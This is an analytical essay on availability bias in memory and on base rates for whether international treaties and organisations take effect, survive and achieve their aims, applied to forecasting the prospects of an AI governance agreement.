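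### Replications

The letter task has held up well. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of the 1973 paper in *Availability*, an entry in its atlas of replications. In that replication, part of the 2016 project Many Labs 3 by Ebersole and colleagues, about 2,900 participants judged the letters. On average, they again overestimated how often the letters come first, by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

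That result supports the idea that easily recalled examples seem more common than they are. It is weaker support for an effect of fame, because the letter task contains nothing famous. The evidence on fame comes from the original experiment and the three later ones with lists of names, all decades old. A large modern replication of the famous-names task would be more relevant to treaties than another test with letters.

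### Counting examples and sensing ease

People can judge frequency from memory either by counting the examples they retrieve or by how easily the examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman defined availability as ease and argued that people can judge this ease without retrieving any examples. Their famous-names experiment cannot show which method people used, because the famous names were easier to recall and people also recalled more of them.

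In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked some participants for a few examples of their own assertive behaviour and others for many, then asked how assertive they were. Listing many examples should make people feel more assertive if they judge by number, but less assertive if they judge by ease, because the last few examples are hard to find. The results appeared to support ease. Similarly, someone who struggled to name a dozen successful treaties might conclude that success is rare, despite having named all twelve.

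Later evidence is mixed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined published and unpublished studies and estimated a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But two large replications of the assertiveness experiment found no significant effect. Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested about 1,300 people in a nationally representative sample, and Groncki and colleagues (2021) tested 659 people, following a plan they had registered in advance.

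Replication Index's blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* argues that the 2018 correction was too weak. It points out that seven results with fewer than ten participants each had a large influence on the estimate, and that six came from one dissertation on children. In the post's analysis of 128 published tests, the average effect is close to zero. About 83% of the tests were statistically significant, but the post estimates that only 8% would have been if researchers had published all their results. If the post is right, survivorship bias has distorted the research literature on availability.

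The blog's conclusion that ease of retrieval lacks credible evidence is broader than the two replications support. Both asked people to rate their own assertiveness, and most people already have settled views about that. The blog's author accepts that the effect may be real for some other judgements, such as how expensive a shop is or how well one remembers an event. The replications also did not show that people count examples, since those who listed many did not rate themselves significantly more assertive.

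If famous successes are easier to remember than obscure failures, treaty base rates will be biased whether writers count the agreements they remember or judge by how easily examples come to mind. Which method people use matters more for the remedy. If they count, asking them to list failed agreements should make their estimates of success less optimistic. If they go by ease, a long list could backfire, because struggling to find the last few failures would make failure seem rare.

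### News coverage and causes of death

A well-known application of availability concerns the news. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes. They also found that newspapers exaggerated the dramatic causes. Murder was 23% less common than suicide, but the papers reported it 9.6 times as often. Many textbooks and popular books have since claimed that this distorted coverage causes the errors in people's estimates.

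Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested that claim with the original data and two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland. The three datasets had 74, 45 and 85 participants. He ranked the causes of death by actual frequency, media coverage and people's estimates, and checked whether dramatic causes ranked too high. He weighed the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another.

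In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes of death too much coverage relative to quiet ones. People's estimates showed a similar distortion only in the American data, where the Bayes factor favoured it by about eight to one. With the three datasets combined, the evidence was about seven to one against it. In every dataset, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates. Pachur infers that people may discount memorable examples if they distrust the source.

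His method would miss some errors that matter for a base rate. He compared rankings of average estimates, so people could rank the causes correctly and still badly misjudge the numbers. A treaty forecast depends on the numbers, such as whether the success rate is 50% or 80%. He also helped run the German and Swiss studies, though that alone is not a reason to doubt them.

Even so, Pachur's findings count against the simple availability argument that exposure to famous treaties automatically distorts judgement. People's estimates of death rates may have been less biased because they had another sample to draw on. Diplomats who have spent their careers on obscure agreements also have such a sample, but an AI researcher who knows treaties mainly through other AI papers probably has few cases to compare with the famous ones.

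### Forecasting from a few analogies

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied investment decisions in private equity, the business of buying stakes in companies to sell later at a profit. They found that forecasts based on an "outside view", which uses a larger reference class of similar cases, were better than forecasts based on a few familiar analogies.

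McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what seems to be the same exercise or a very similar one. A group at a private-equity firm first forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps needed to reach its targets, and the median forecast was about 50%. The group then used a table to compare the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, a blog post that retells an account in David Epstein's book *Range*, gives a smaller gap: investors expected 50% more from their own deals than from similar outside deals, and lowered their forecasts when they noticed this.

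The investors were optimistic at least partly because they had studied their own deal in detail, so the exercise doesn't isolate the effect of familiar analogies. Some AI governance writers may be in a similar position, since someone who has worked out a treaty proposal clause by clause knows a lot about how it is meant to succeed. However, the size of the investors' error is little guide to the size of the writers' error.

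In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues predicted film revenues using similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with judgements of how closely past cases resemble the new one. It produced better forecasts than regression models, which estimate a statistical relationship between a film's features and its revenue. A forecaster choosing between Scharre's wide range of weapons bans and the narrower set of security agreements that Wasil and colleagues compared could similarly keep the larger set and give more weight to the agreements that most resemble an AI accord. The weights would still be a matter of judgement, and someone who considers the NPT uniquely relevant could weight it so heavily that the other cases hardly counted.

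People often use very few cases. The head of a major film studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue and had never used more than two. The same article reports that in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, took little more than 36 hours to compile a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts that resembled the war in Iraq, with the strategies and outcome of each. Building a modest reference class therefore need not be a major research project.

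### Structured analogies in conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined way of using remembered cases. They gave experts descriptions of eight conflicts and asked what the parties would decide. With structured analogies, an expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast from these answers.

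According to innovations report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts who used unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Structured analogies raised accuracy to 46%, and to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. Working with others did not help.

Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), gives the numbers behind an earlier version of these results. Forty-one experts made 60 forecasts on their own with structured analogies and 96 with unaided judgement. Forecasts made with structured analogies were right 45% of the time, and those made with unaided judgement about a third of the time. Even if every forecast counts as independent, the 95% margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 16 points either way. The thesis is therefore good evidence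 that structured analogies beat guessing, but weaker evidence that they beat unaided experts.

Green and Armstrong also did not randomly assign experts to have two analogies and direct experience, so the 60% figure may partly reflect other differences between those experts and the rest, or conflicts that were easier to predict. The result suggests that one analogy is too few, but it does not show that finding a second would improve a given expert's forecast.

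Structured analogies do not remove availability bias either. The experts still chose their cases from memory, so an expert who remembered only famous conflicts would have rated and matched only those. The method mainly structures what experts do after they recall their cases. It would require an AI governance writer to state how similar the NPT is to the proposed accord and what outcome it implies, but it would not add forgotten treaties to the list.

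Role play did better than either. In the thesis, 492 participants, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, and 62% of the resulting forecasts were right. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, were right about a third of the time. Role play has an obvious use for AI agreements, where the main doubt is often how rival governments would respond to each other's offers. But it predicts a particular decision and cannot supply a base rate.

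*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts, and found that the unaided experts did little better than the novices. More confident forecasts were not more accurate either. According to INFORMS's release of the same title, 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence ones 41% of the time, though these groups are small enough that the difference could be chance.

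### From students to treaty experts

None of these experiments used treaties or recruited people who work on AI policy. The students in the famous-names experiment heard 39 names once, in under 80 seconds, and answered from memory, whereas a specialist in international law has spent years studying agreements and can consult a database before publishing.

Knowing more cases does not necessarily correct the bias. If an expert is 1.5 times as likely to remember a successful agreement as a failed one, the remembered share is equally distorted whether the expert recalls 20 agreements or 200. The distortion disappears only as recall approaches the full set, which is unrealistic with many thousands of agreements. Tversky and Kahneman mention an earlier study in which six editors of a student publication judged letter pairs from their own writing. All six made the usual mistake of overestimating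 how often the pairs came at the beginning of words, even though they knew the material well. Six people are far too few to settle whether familiarity corrects the bias.

Experts may also use analogies more often than laboratory participants do. *The Structure and Function of Spontaneous Analogising in Domain-Based Problem Solving* contrasts laboratory studies, in which people rarely apply a past solution without a hint, with studies of real work, in which experts often bring up analogies unprompted. This could help experts, who have better analogies to choose from, but it also gives the selection of cases more influence over their conclusions.

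Access to sources is probably the strongest reason to expect smaller errors among experts, but it helps only if they use those sources to choose their cases, rather than just to check details of agreements they already have in mind. A search for "NPT compliance", for example, will turn up excellent material on the NPT but nothing on treaties the searcher has forgotten.

A fairly simple experiment could test how far the bias affects treaty experts. Researchers would draw up two lists of real agreements and mark whether each is still in force. In one, most of the famous agreements would be in force and most of the obscure ones would have ended. The other would reverse this, with famous agreements that have ended, such as the ABM and INF treaties, and obscure ones that survive. Both lists would contain the same share of agreements in force. Treaty lawyers, diplomats and AI governance writers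 would each be randomly assigned one list to read and, after a short delay, estimate that share. A separate group would write down the agreements they remembered.

If fame biases expert judgement, people who read the first list should give higher estimates than those who read the second. Assuming individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 63 people per list would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Half the participants could also get a treaty register and an hour to write a forecast for a new agreement. If the gap between the lists disappeared in this group, that would mean the bias matters for quick judgements but much less for published work.

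## How many agreements take effect and survive

A forecaster who counts agreements from a list does not have to rely on memory, but the result still depends on how the compilers chose the entries, when they stopped counting and what they treated as failure. The main counts of treaties and of organisations differ on all three, so a forecaster cannot simply multiply one rate by another to get the chance that a new agreement will take effect and last.

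### Entry into force

*Limited acceptance of international treaties*, an entry in the Union of International Associations' online encyclopedia of world problems, reports that 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General (77%) had taken effect by June 1968. A treaty's depositary keeps the official text and records which states have ratified it. The entry also reports that 43 of the 53 inter-American treaties deposited with the Organization of American States (81%) had taken effect by July 1984.

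The Union does not give a source for its 1968 figure. The figure may come from the United Nations' *Annual report of the Secretary-General on the work of the Organization* (1968), which covers the year to 15 June 1968. Sprudzs's *Status of Multilateral Treaties* (1972) takes yearly totals of deposited treaties from the same series. The figure may instead come from *Wider Acceptance of Multilateral Treaties*, a 1969 study by the UN Institute for Training and Research.

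Some of the other 41 treaties were only a year or two old and took effect later. The UN's two covenants on human rights, adopted in December 1966, took effect in 1976. Its convention against racial discrimination, adopted in December 1965, took effect in January 1969. Adding these three raises the share to 79%, and others probably followed, so 77% is a minimum for the share that eventually took effect.

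Recent treaties can lower such a rate considerably. Suppose that 30 of the 179 had been open to ratification for less than three years, and that 12 of those 30 were in force. Of the other 149, 126 would have taken effect, or 85%. The true ages may have been quite different, but a forecaster should still count only treaties that have had time to collect ratifications, or record how many years each one took.

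The problem affects current counts too. States adopted an agreement on marine life in the high seas in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to a United Nations notice. A count at the end of 2025 would have grouped it with the test-ban treaty, which is still not in force after thirty years.

A newer total than the one from 1968 would be more useful, but the online index to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* doesn't give one for treaties in force. The index has 704 entries, but some are not separate treaties. Of the first eight, three are amendments to the UN Charter and two are sets of declarations by states. The Peace Palace Library's *United Nations Treaty Collection* puts the number of treaties at more than 560.

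A researcher could produce a new count fairly easily, since the UN publishes the date each treaty took effect. They would have to decide whether an amendment counts as a separate agreement, and distinguish treaties still in effect from those that later ended, which the UN marks with an asterisk in *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2024). The 1968 figure includes any treaty that had ever taken effect, so it is not a survival rate.

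Strong support during negotiations does not guarantee ratification. The Union of International Associations notes that governments adopted almost all UN treaties by very large majorities, but only a minority of states have accepted some of them. The reasons are partly administrative. Most developing countries sent a single delegate to the talks on the biodiversity and climate conventions, who then had to persuade other ministries, the cabinet and parliament to act, so a treaty can stall even if no one opposes it.

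A shortage of staff would matter less for an AI accord among a few rich states. A more likely obstacle is that one government whose ratification the treaty requires will refuse to ratify it, as happened with the test ban. The 77% figure combines both kinds of delay and covers treaties on subjects as different as road signs and human rights. It is a reasonable starting estimate for a broad UN treaty, but a much weaker one for a pact between rivals.

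### What treaty registers leave out

The United Nations Treaty Series cannot be used to estimate how often treaties take effect, even though it contains many thousands of agreements, including those between two states. Article 102 of the UN Charter obliges members to register every treaty as soon as possible, as the United Nations restated in a 2020 report on registration. But the UN's regulations allow registration only after a treaty has come into force between at least two parties, so a random sample from the Series would give an estimate of 100%.

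The list of treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General avoids that error because it includes treaties still waiting to take effect. But it is much narrower, leaving out bilateral arms treaties such as START II, treaties deposited with governments, such as the NPT and the BWC, and drafts that no conference adopted.

Many agreements that did take effect are also missing from the registers. Sprudzs cites research by Peter Rohn, including studies of Canada and Turkey, that found a gap between the Treaty Series and countries' own treaty records. Sprudzs presumed that the same gap affected multilateral treaties made under international organisations, especially before 1946. He also quotes a lawyer who complained in 1955 that no single source listed all the treaties of the United States or showed their current status.

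A treaty register can also change because of what its compilers choose to include. The number of treaties deposited with the Secretary-General rose unusually fast in 1970–71, which Sprudzs attributes to the UN's decision to add some League of Nations treaties that its earlier reports had omitted. If those older treaties had a different success rate from the rest, adding them would have changed the overall rate even if governments behaved the same.

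Non-binding agreements are a larger omission. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, would not appear in a treaty register. Such agreements usually need no ratification, so including them would raise the share of agreements that take effect. It might also lower the share that last, because governments can drop them without formal notice. If the United States continues to favour non-binding agreements, as Maas and Villalobos describe, treaty registers will cover a shrinking share of the agreements governments make.

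### Withdrawals and expiries

A treaty can end for all its parties at once, as New START did in February 2026. More often, one party leaves and the treaty remains in force for the others. The United States left both the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Lithuania left the convention against cluster munitions in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

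Those five were the first states to leave the landmine treaty, which took effect in March 1999. A forecaster who used its first 26 years as a base rate would have put the chance of any withdrawal close to zero. The departures removed only about 3% of the treaty's more than 160 parties. But all five states border Russia, which never joined, and after Russia invaded Ukraine they had stronger military reasons to want mines than most other parties did.

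A low average rate of withdrawal can therefore hide a high rate among the states that find a treaty's limits most costly. The number of parties that leave is also a poor measure of what a treaty loses. The Paris Agreement lost one party out of nearly 200, but that party is the world's second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases. Only a few countries can develop the most advanced AI systems, so a treaty to restrain those countries could lose most of its value if one of them left.

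### Organisations that died or stopped working

Organisations are easier to track than treaties because they hold meetings, employ staff and have an address. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) compares its results with several earlier counts. The broadest of these, a 2020 study by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, found that of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015.

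Her definition of death includes several different events. States replaced 61 of the dead organisations with a successor, merged 40 into other bodies and formally dissolved 58. Another 48 lapsed through more than ten years of inactivity, and four ended when their founding treaties expired. These figures account for 211 of the 218. Without the replacements and mergers, the share that died falls from 39% to about 20%.

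Both percentages are reasonable, depending on the question. A government that wants to know whether a new AI agency will still exist under the same name and mandate should start from 39%. If it wants to know whether states will keep cooperating on the problem in some form, 20% is closer, although a successor may take over only part of the old body's work.

The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had died within 20 years of their founding. That average leaves out the organisations still operating, so it can't be used as the life expectancy of a new one. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015. An estimate of life expectancy has to include the survivors' years so far.

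Death rates also varied over time. In the 1940s, 29% of organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. Of the 47 that existed when the First World War began, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. So a forecast for an AI body depends heavily on the likelihood of a serious conflict between great powers, and a rate averaged over two centuries includes both world wars.

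Security organisations had the highest death rates, but the difference was statistically significant only when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted replaced and merged organisations as survivors. Organisations with worldwide membership died less often than regional ones (28% compared with 41%). A global body that enforced limits on AI would belong to a safer group by membership and a riskier one by purpose, and these rates do not show which would matter more.

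In 2018 Julia Gray classed about 52% of the international economic organisations she studied as functioning, 38% as zombies, which survive without achieving much, and 10% as dead. The survival rate is therefore 90% if zombies count as survivors and 52% if they count as failures. This gap is larger than the one between including and excluding replaced organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Gray studied only economic organisations, so her 38% may not hold for those in arms control or science.

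The Arab Maghreb Union, a bloc of five North African states, shows how hard a zombie can be to classify. Gray says it stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre count it as dead because its members have not held a full meeting since 2007, but they note that its secretariat still operates. The dataset they used had listed it as alive, because its records stopped in 2014 and an organisation counted as dead only after ten years without a meeting.

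### Major and minor organisations

None of these overall rates shows whether prominent bodies last longer than obscure ones. Dijkstra, of Maastricht University, and Debre, of the University of Potsdam, come closest to making this comparison. They began with the Correlates of War dataset, which covers 534 IGOs since 1815. Its compilers class an organisation as dead if it no longer has three member states, a full meeting at least once a decade, or a secretariat with an address. They put organisations that continued under another name or joined another body in a separate category.

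Dijkstra and Debre call an organisation major if it meets any one of three conditions:

- **Membership.** At least half of all existing states belonged to it at some point. Between the world wars that meant about 33 members, and today it means almost 100.
- **Formal powers.** It has procedures for mediation, arbitration or court-like rulings, or other means of pressing states to comply.
- **Staff.** It has at least 50 staff, usually according to the last year in which it reported a figure.

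All other organisations are minor. The results, before Dijkstra and Debre corrected any individual cases, were as follows.

| Group | Organisations | Dead | Share dead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All organisations | 534 | 140 | 26% |
| Minor | 381 | 124 | 33% |
| Major, by any condition | 153 | 16 | 10% |
| At least half of states as members | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Strong formal powers | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| At least 50 staff | 126 | 6 | 5% |
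| At least 300 staff | 49 | 1 | 2% |
| All three conditions | 11 | 0 | 0% |

The survival rate was 90% for major organisations and 74% for all 534, so someone who knew only the major ones would overestimate how many survive. Minor organisations died at about three times the rate of major ones. The last row shows no deaths among the 11 organisations that meet all three conditions, but this is weak evidence that their risk is lower. If they had the same 10% risk as other major organisations, there would still be about a 30% chance that none had died.

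### Why 21 deaths do not give 10%

The article also lists 21 major organisations that died, while the table has 16. Dijkstra and Debre calculated the 10% from the original dataset, then found five more deaths when they checked the individual cases.

Two of the five, the International Refugee Organization and the Allied commission that governed the Rhineland after the First World War, were already among the 140 dead. They were in the minor group because data on their staff and powers were missing. The other three were already in the major group. The dataset had listed the League of Nations and the International Institute of Agriculture as replaced, and the Arab Maghreb Union as alive.

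If we move the first two organisations between groups and add the other three deaths, 21 of 155 major organisations (14%) and 122 of 379 minor ones (32%) died. The death rate for minor organisations is then about 2.4 times the rate for major ones, instead of 3.1 times.

Some of the 21 deaths are doubtful. The commission that protects the river Moselle from pollution still has a working secretariat in Trier, Germany. The Organization for European Economic Cooperation, which administered American aid after the Second World War, became the OECD, and an earlier version of the dataset classed it as replaced. The satellite organisation Intelsat was privatised, but a small intergovernmental body still oversees it. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that the true number of major deaths is more than a dozen but less than two dozen, which would put the rate between about 8% and 15%.

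Even 15% is less than half the rate for minor organisations, so these errors cannot explain the whole difference. But Dijkstra and Debre looked for errors mainly among the major organisations. They checked the minor ones only for dead organisations that should have counted as major. Records of small organisations are probably worse, and some organisations that the compilers classed as dead may still be operating, as the Moselle commission is. Others may have disappeared without leaving enough evidence to enter the dataset.

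### Size is not fame

The criteria for a major organisation do not measure how well known it is. The African and Malagasy Coffee Organisation, which had nine members and six staff, qualifies because of its strong formal powers. The Moselle commission also qualifies, with three members and two staff. Few AI governance writers are likely to have heard of either, while the League of Nations is famous largely because it failed. The difference between 10% and 33% is therefore a rough proxy for the effect of prominence.

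A stricter definition brings the group closer to the organisations people know. Dijkstra and Debre report that Hooghe and colleagues studied 76 organisations from 1950 onwards, each with at least 30 staff and regular annual meetings, and found that only two (about 3%) had died. The period also matters, because starting in 1950 leaves out the organisations that died in the two world wars.

Some of the difference may also arise because surviving longer helps an organisation qualify as major. The data count membership if it reached half of all states at any time, so an organisation that survives for a century has more chances to qualify than one that closes after five years.

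Staff numbers could also distort the comparison. A failing organisation may have cut most of its staff before its last report, so a body that was once large may be classed as minor. The International Refugee Organization went from nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 to 677 at the end of 1951, shortly before it closed. It would still have passed the threshold, but a smaller organisation that shrank as fast might not. However, Dijkstra and Debre cite their own earlier finding that very few organisations that start with fewer than 50 staff ever exceed that number, so growth over time probably explains little of the staff result.

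Missing data work in the same direction. An organisation with no record of its staff or powers could qualify as major only through its membership, and records are more likely to be missing for bodies that closed long ago. Dijkstra and Debre searched the dead organisations for such cases and found two, the refugee organisation and the Rhineland commission. Both have a substantial historical literature, and an equally large but less studied body would have been harder to find.

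### Why large organisations last

Dijkstra and Debre describe four good reasons to think that size itself offers an organisation some protection. States can give an organisation a new purpose because its command structure, expertise or rules are still useful, as they did with NATO after the Cold War. Replacing a large body requires long negotiations with an uncertain result, so governments often tolerate one that performs poorly. Officials can look for new work when the original task ends, and they can lobby friendly governments when someone proposes closure.

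All four depend on having something to preserve, such as staff, buildings, procedures or a membership that would be hard to assemble again. An AI treaty with a large inspectorate would have that protection, but a short agreement with no secretariat would lack it, even if it became famous. The IAEA may therefore be a fair guide to how long an AI inspectorate would last, but a poor one for an agreement that relies on states' own reports.

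The League of Nations shows how the protection can fail. Japan and Germany left in 1933 and Italy in 1937, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. The League kept operating during the Second World War with a much reduced staff in Geneva and other officials scattered abroad, and its secretariat tried to preserve it. But the victors wanted a fresh start, and the two strongest were outside the League. The United States had never joined, and the Soviet Union resented its expulsion. The victors accepted the effort of negotiating a new organisation, and the League's members dissolved it in 1946.

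The UN took over the League's buildings, archives, some of its capital and about 200 of its officials, so the dataset's compilers classed the League as replaced. Dijkstra and Debre class it as dead because the UN had a new charter, different members and a different headquarters. The League failed to keep the peace, but some of its work continued in the UN.

The International Refugee Organization is even harder to count as a failure. States created it in 1946 as a temporary body for people displaced by the war in Europe. It provided camps and resettlement support to about 1.5 million people. It closed in 1952, when most of that work was finished and the United States, which had paid more than half of its costs, wanted to stop paying. Refugees elsewhere still needed help, and a smaller UN office took over helping them.

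Of the 21 organisations, three ended mainly because their mandates had expired or they had achieved much of what states created them to do. More ambitious arrangements replaced six others after the Second World War. Another three, including the Warsaw Pact, lost their purpose as the Soviet Union collapsed or the Commonwealth became less cohesive. Only one closed because of mismanagement. A forecaster who treated all 21 as failures would therefore overstate how often major organisations fail. The surviving organisations are not all successes either, because they include Gray's zombies.

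### From organisations to treaties

Survival rates for organisations do not carry over directly to treaties. The BWC has stayed in force for more than fifty years without an organisation of its own to enforce it, while the test-ban treaty has a working organisation in Vienna but is not in force. A treaty may still bind its parties after its organisation stops meeting. Ten years of inactivity would be an odd test for a treaty that only forbids something, because a ban on a weapon that no party wants can work without any meetings.

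The data on organisations also begin at a later stage than the treaty counts. An IGO enters the dataset only once it has members and a secretariat, so proposals that were never adopted, such as the Baruch Plan, are not counted as failures. The 90% survival rate for major organisations therefore applies only to those that states agreed to create. An AI agency that exists only in policy papers would first have to be created, and neither the 534 organisations nor the 179 treaties provide an estimate of how likely that is.

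## Whether treaties achieve what they were made for

An agreement can take effect, last for decades and still change nothing. Its parties may break it, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. They may also comply because it requires only what they were going to do anyway. Both kinds count as successes in survival rates.

A party complies with a treaty when its behaviour matches the treaty's rules. The treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose several states agree to cut a pollutant by 10% and all of them do, but cheaper technology would have cut it by 9% anyway. The states have complied fully, but the treaty's effect is one percentage point.

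Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty, so researchers usually compare members with non-members, or the same states before and after they joined. Such comparisons can mislead because governments choose whether to join. A government that wants nuclear weapons, for example, has a good reason to stay out of the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built them, while nearly all the members that joined without nuclear weapons still have none. This difference makes the treaty look extremely effective, but part of it reflects what governments already wanted.

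### The Hoffman review

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, combines the results of existing research on treaties' effects. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. Their statistical analysis used 199 estimates from 82 of these studies, and the review covers 53 treaties. They had published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose methods that suit the results.

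The studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. They then compared the average result across six policy areas and tested whether particular treaty features were associated with better results.

Only trade and finance treaties had measurable intended effects on average. The table combines that result with a count of enforcement clauses from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body.

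| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement clauses | Measurable intended effect on average |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief on the review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports some of the more surprising results. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes and civil liberties: it reduced child labour and eased migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring the treaties.

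The evidence on that convention is thin, however. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a 2019 study, identifies only one earlier quantitative analysis of the effects of adopting it. That analysis found weak evidence that ratification raised measles vaccination rates, and no significant effect on rates for another childhood vaccine. The finding that the convention performed poorly therefore probably depends on a few studies, and their results vary with the outcome they measure.

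### What the averages can show

A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. The standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so an effect that gives a Z of 1 in a study with 100 observations would give a Z of 2 in a similar study with 400.

Some of the gap in measured effects between trade treaties and other treaties could come from better data on trade. Economists often study trade between pairs of countries, and 150 countries form 11,175 pairs, whereas a study of national human rights scores would have only 150 observations a year. The pairs are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller than these numbers suggest.

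A result of "no measurable effect" also does not show that a treaty had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or lack enough rigorous studies to show that they did, which is a weaker claim than the one in the review's title. An average near zero can include treaties that worked well, so it is compatible with the Montreal Protocol's success.

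The review also does not provide a base rate, because it compares average effects and does not class each treaty as a success or failure. Twenty of the 53 treaties (38%) concern trade or finance, but that is not the share that succeeded. To calculate a success rate, a forecaster would need a threshold for success and an estimate for every treaty.

Later commentary on environmental treaties is similarly pessimistic. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed for the second time in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued in *Nature* that most environmental treaties have been ineffective, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. They say the treaties produce many meetings and decisions but have little impact on the world. They argue for reform and do not re-estimate the effects in the Hoffman review, which included only five environmental treaties.

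### Enforcement, forums and timing

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

The evidence for that advice is thin, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement clauses, and both were environmental. Those two may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much their members already cared about the problem. The result is a reason to take enforcement seriously, but it cannot show that adding sanctions to another treaty would make it work.

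The result on oversight appears to conflict with Wasil and colleagues' view that an AI agreement will probably need verification as a foundation. But inspections could be necessary for enforcement even if they don't improve outcomes on their own, since states can only punish cheating they detect.

The review also found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better. Those negotiated through economic bodies, such as the World Trade Organization, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Large negotiations may weaken a text because more governments have to accept it. Another possible reason, which Poirier gives in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, is that members of small groups are often "already like-minded". If so, small groups would look successful partly because of who joined them. The forum result may also partly repeat the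 trade result, because economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties.

Effects were larger when studies measured them from signing. Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when a treaty came into force. He attributes this to socialisation, meaning that governments adopt new norms while they negotiate and sign. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are already changing their policies, so most of the change is over by the time the treaty binds them. Either way, entry into force is a poor marker of when a treaty starts to matter.

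### Arms control and security

Security treaties, the group closest to many AI proposals, had no significant intended effect on average. The review is a weak test of arms control, though. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes most of the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow that AI governance writers cite. It also included at most 25 security treaties, because they belong to a group of 28 that includes treaties from three other policy areas.

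None of those 28 treaties had an enforcement clause, so the review could not test whether enforcement improves security treaties. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that it would, but they are extrapolating from the two environmental treaties. Arms control does have some penalties, such as the OPCW's suspension of Syria's rights, but one case is not enough to tell how much penalties help.

The review may also have missed studies that measure success by counting warheads or missile tests, because its search was designed around health and the conditions that affect it. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed comparing areas such as environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade, but did not name security.

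Security outcomes are hard to study statistically. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and almost every country belongs to the NPT, so there are few non-members to compare with members. A treaty could therefore have a large and valuable effect without producing a high Z-statistic.

### Which treaties researchers evaluate

The Hoffman review is itself a selected sample. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) puts the number of international treaties at more than 250,000 and acknowledges that researchers have evaluated few of them, so the value of the rest is unknown. The review's 53 treaties are about 0.02% of that total, but the total appears to include agreements between two states, which the review left out. The 53 would be about 9% of the roughly 560 treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General, though some of them may not be on that list.

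The evaluated treaties are probably more prominent than the average treaty. Reports on the review single out treaties such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the Kyoto Protocol, which are among the best known in their fields. A statistical study usually needs many member states and years of data, which excludes agreements that never took effect and most short-lived ones. Researchers also have more reason to study controversial treaties.

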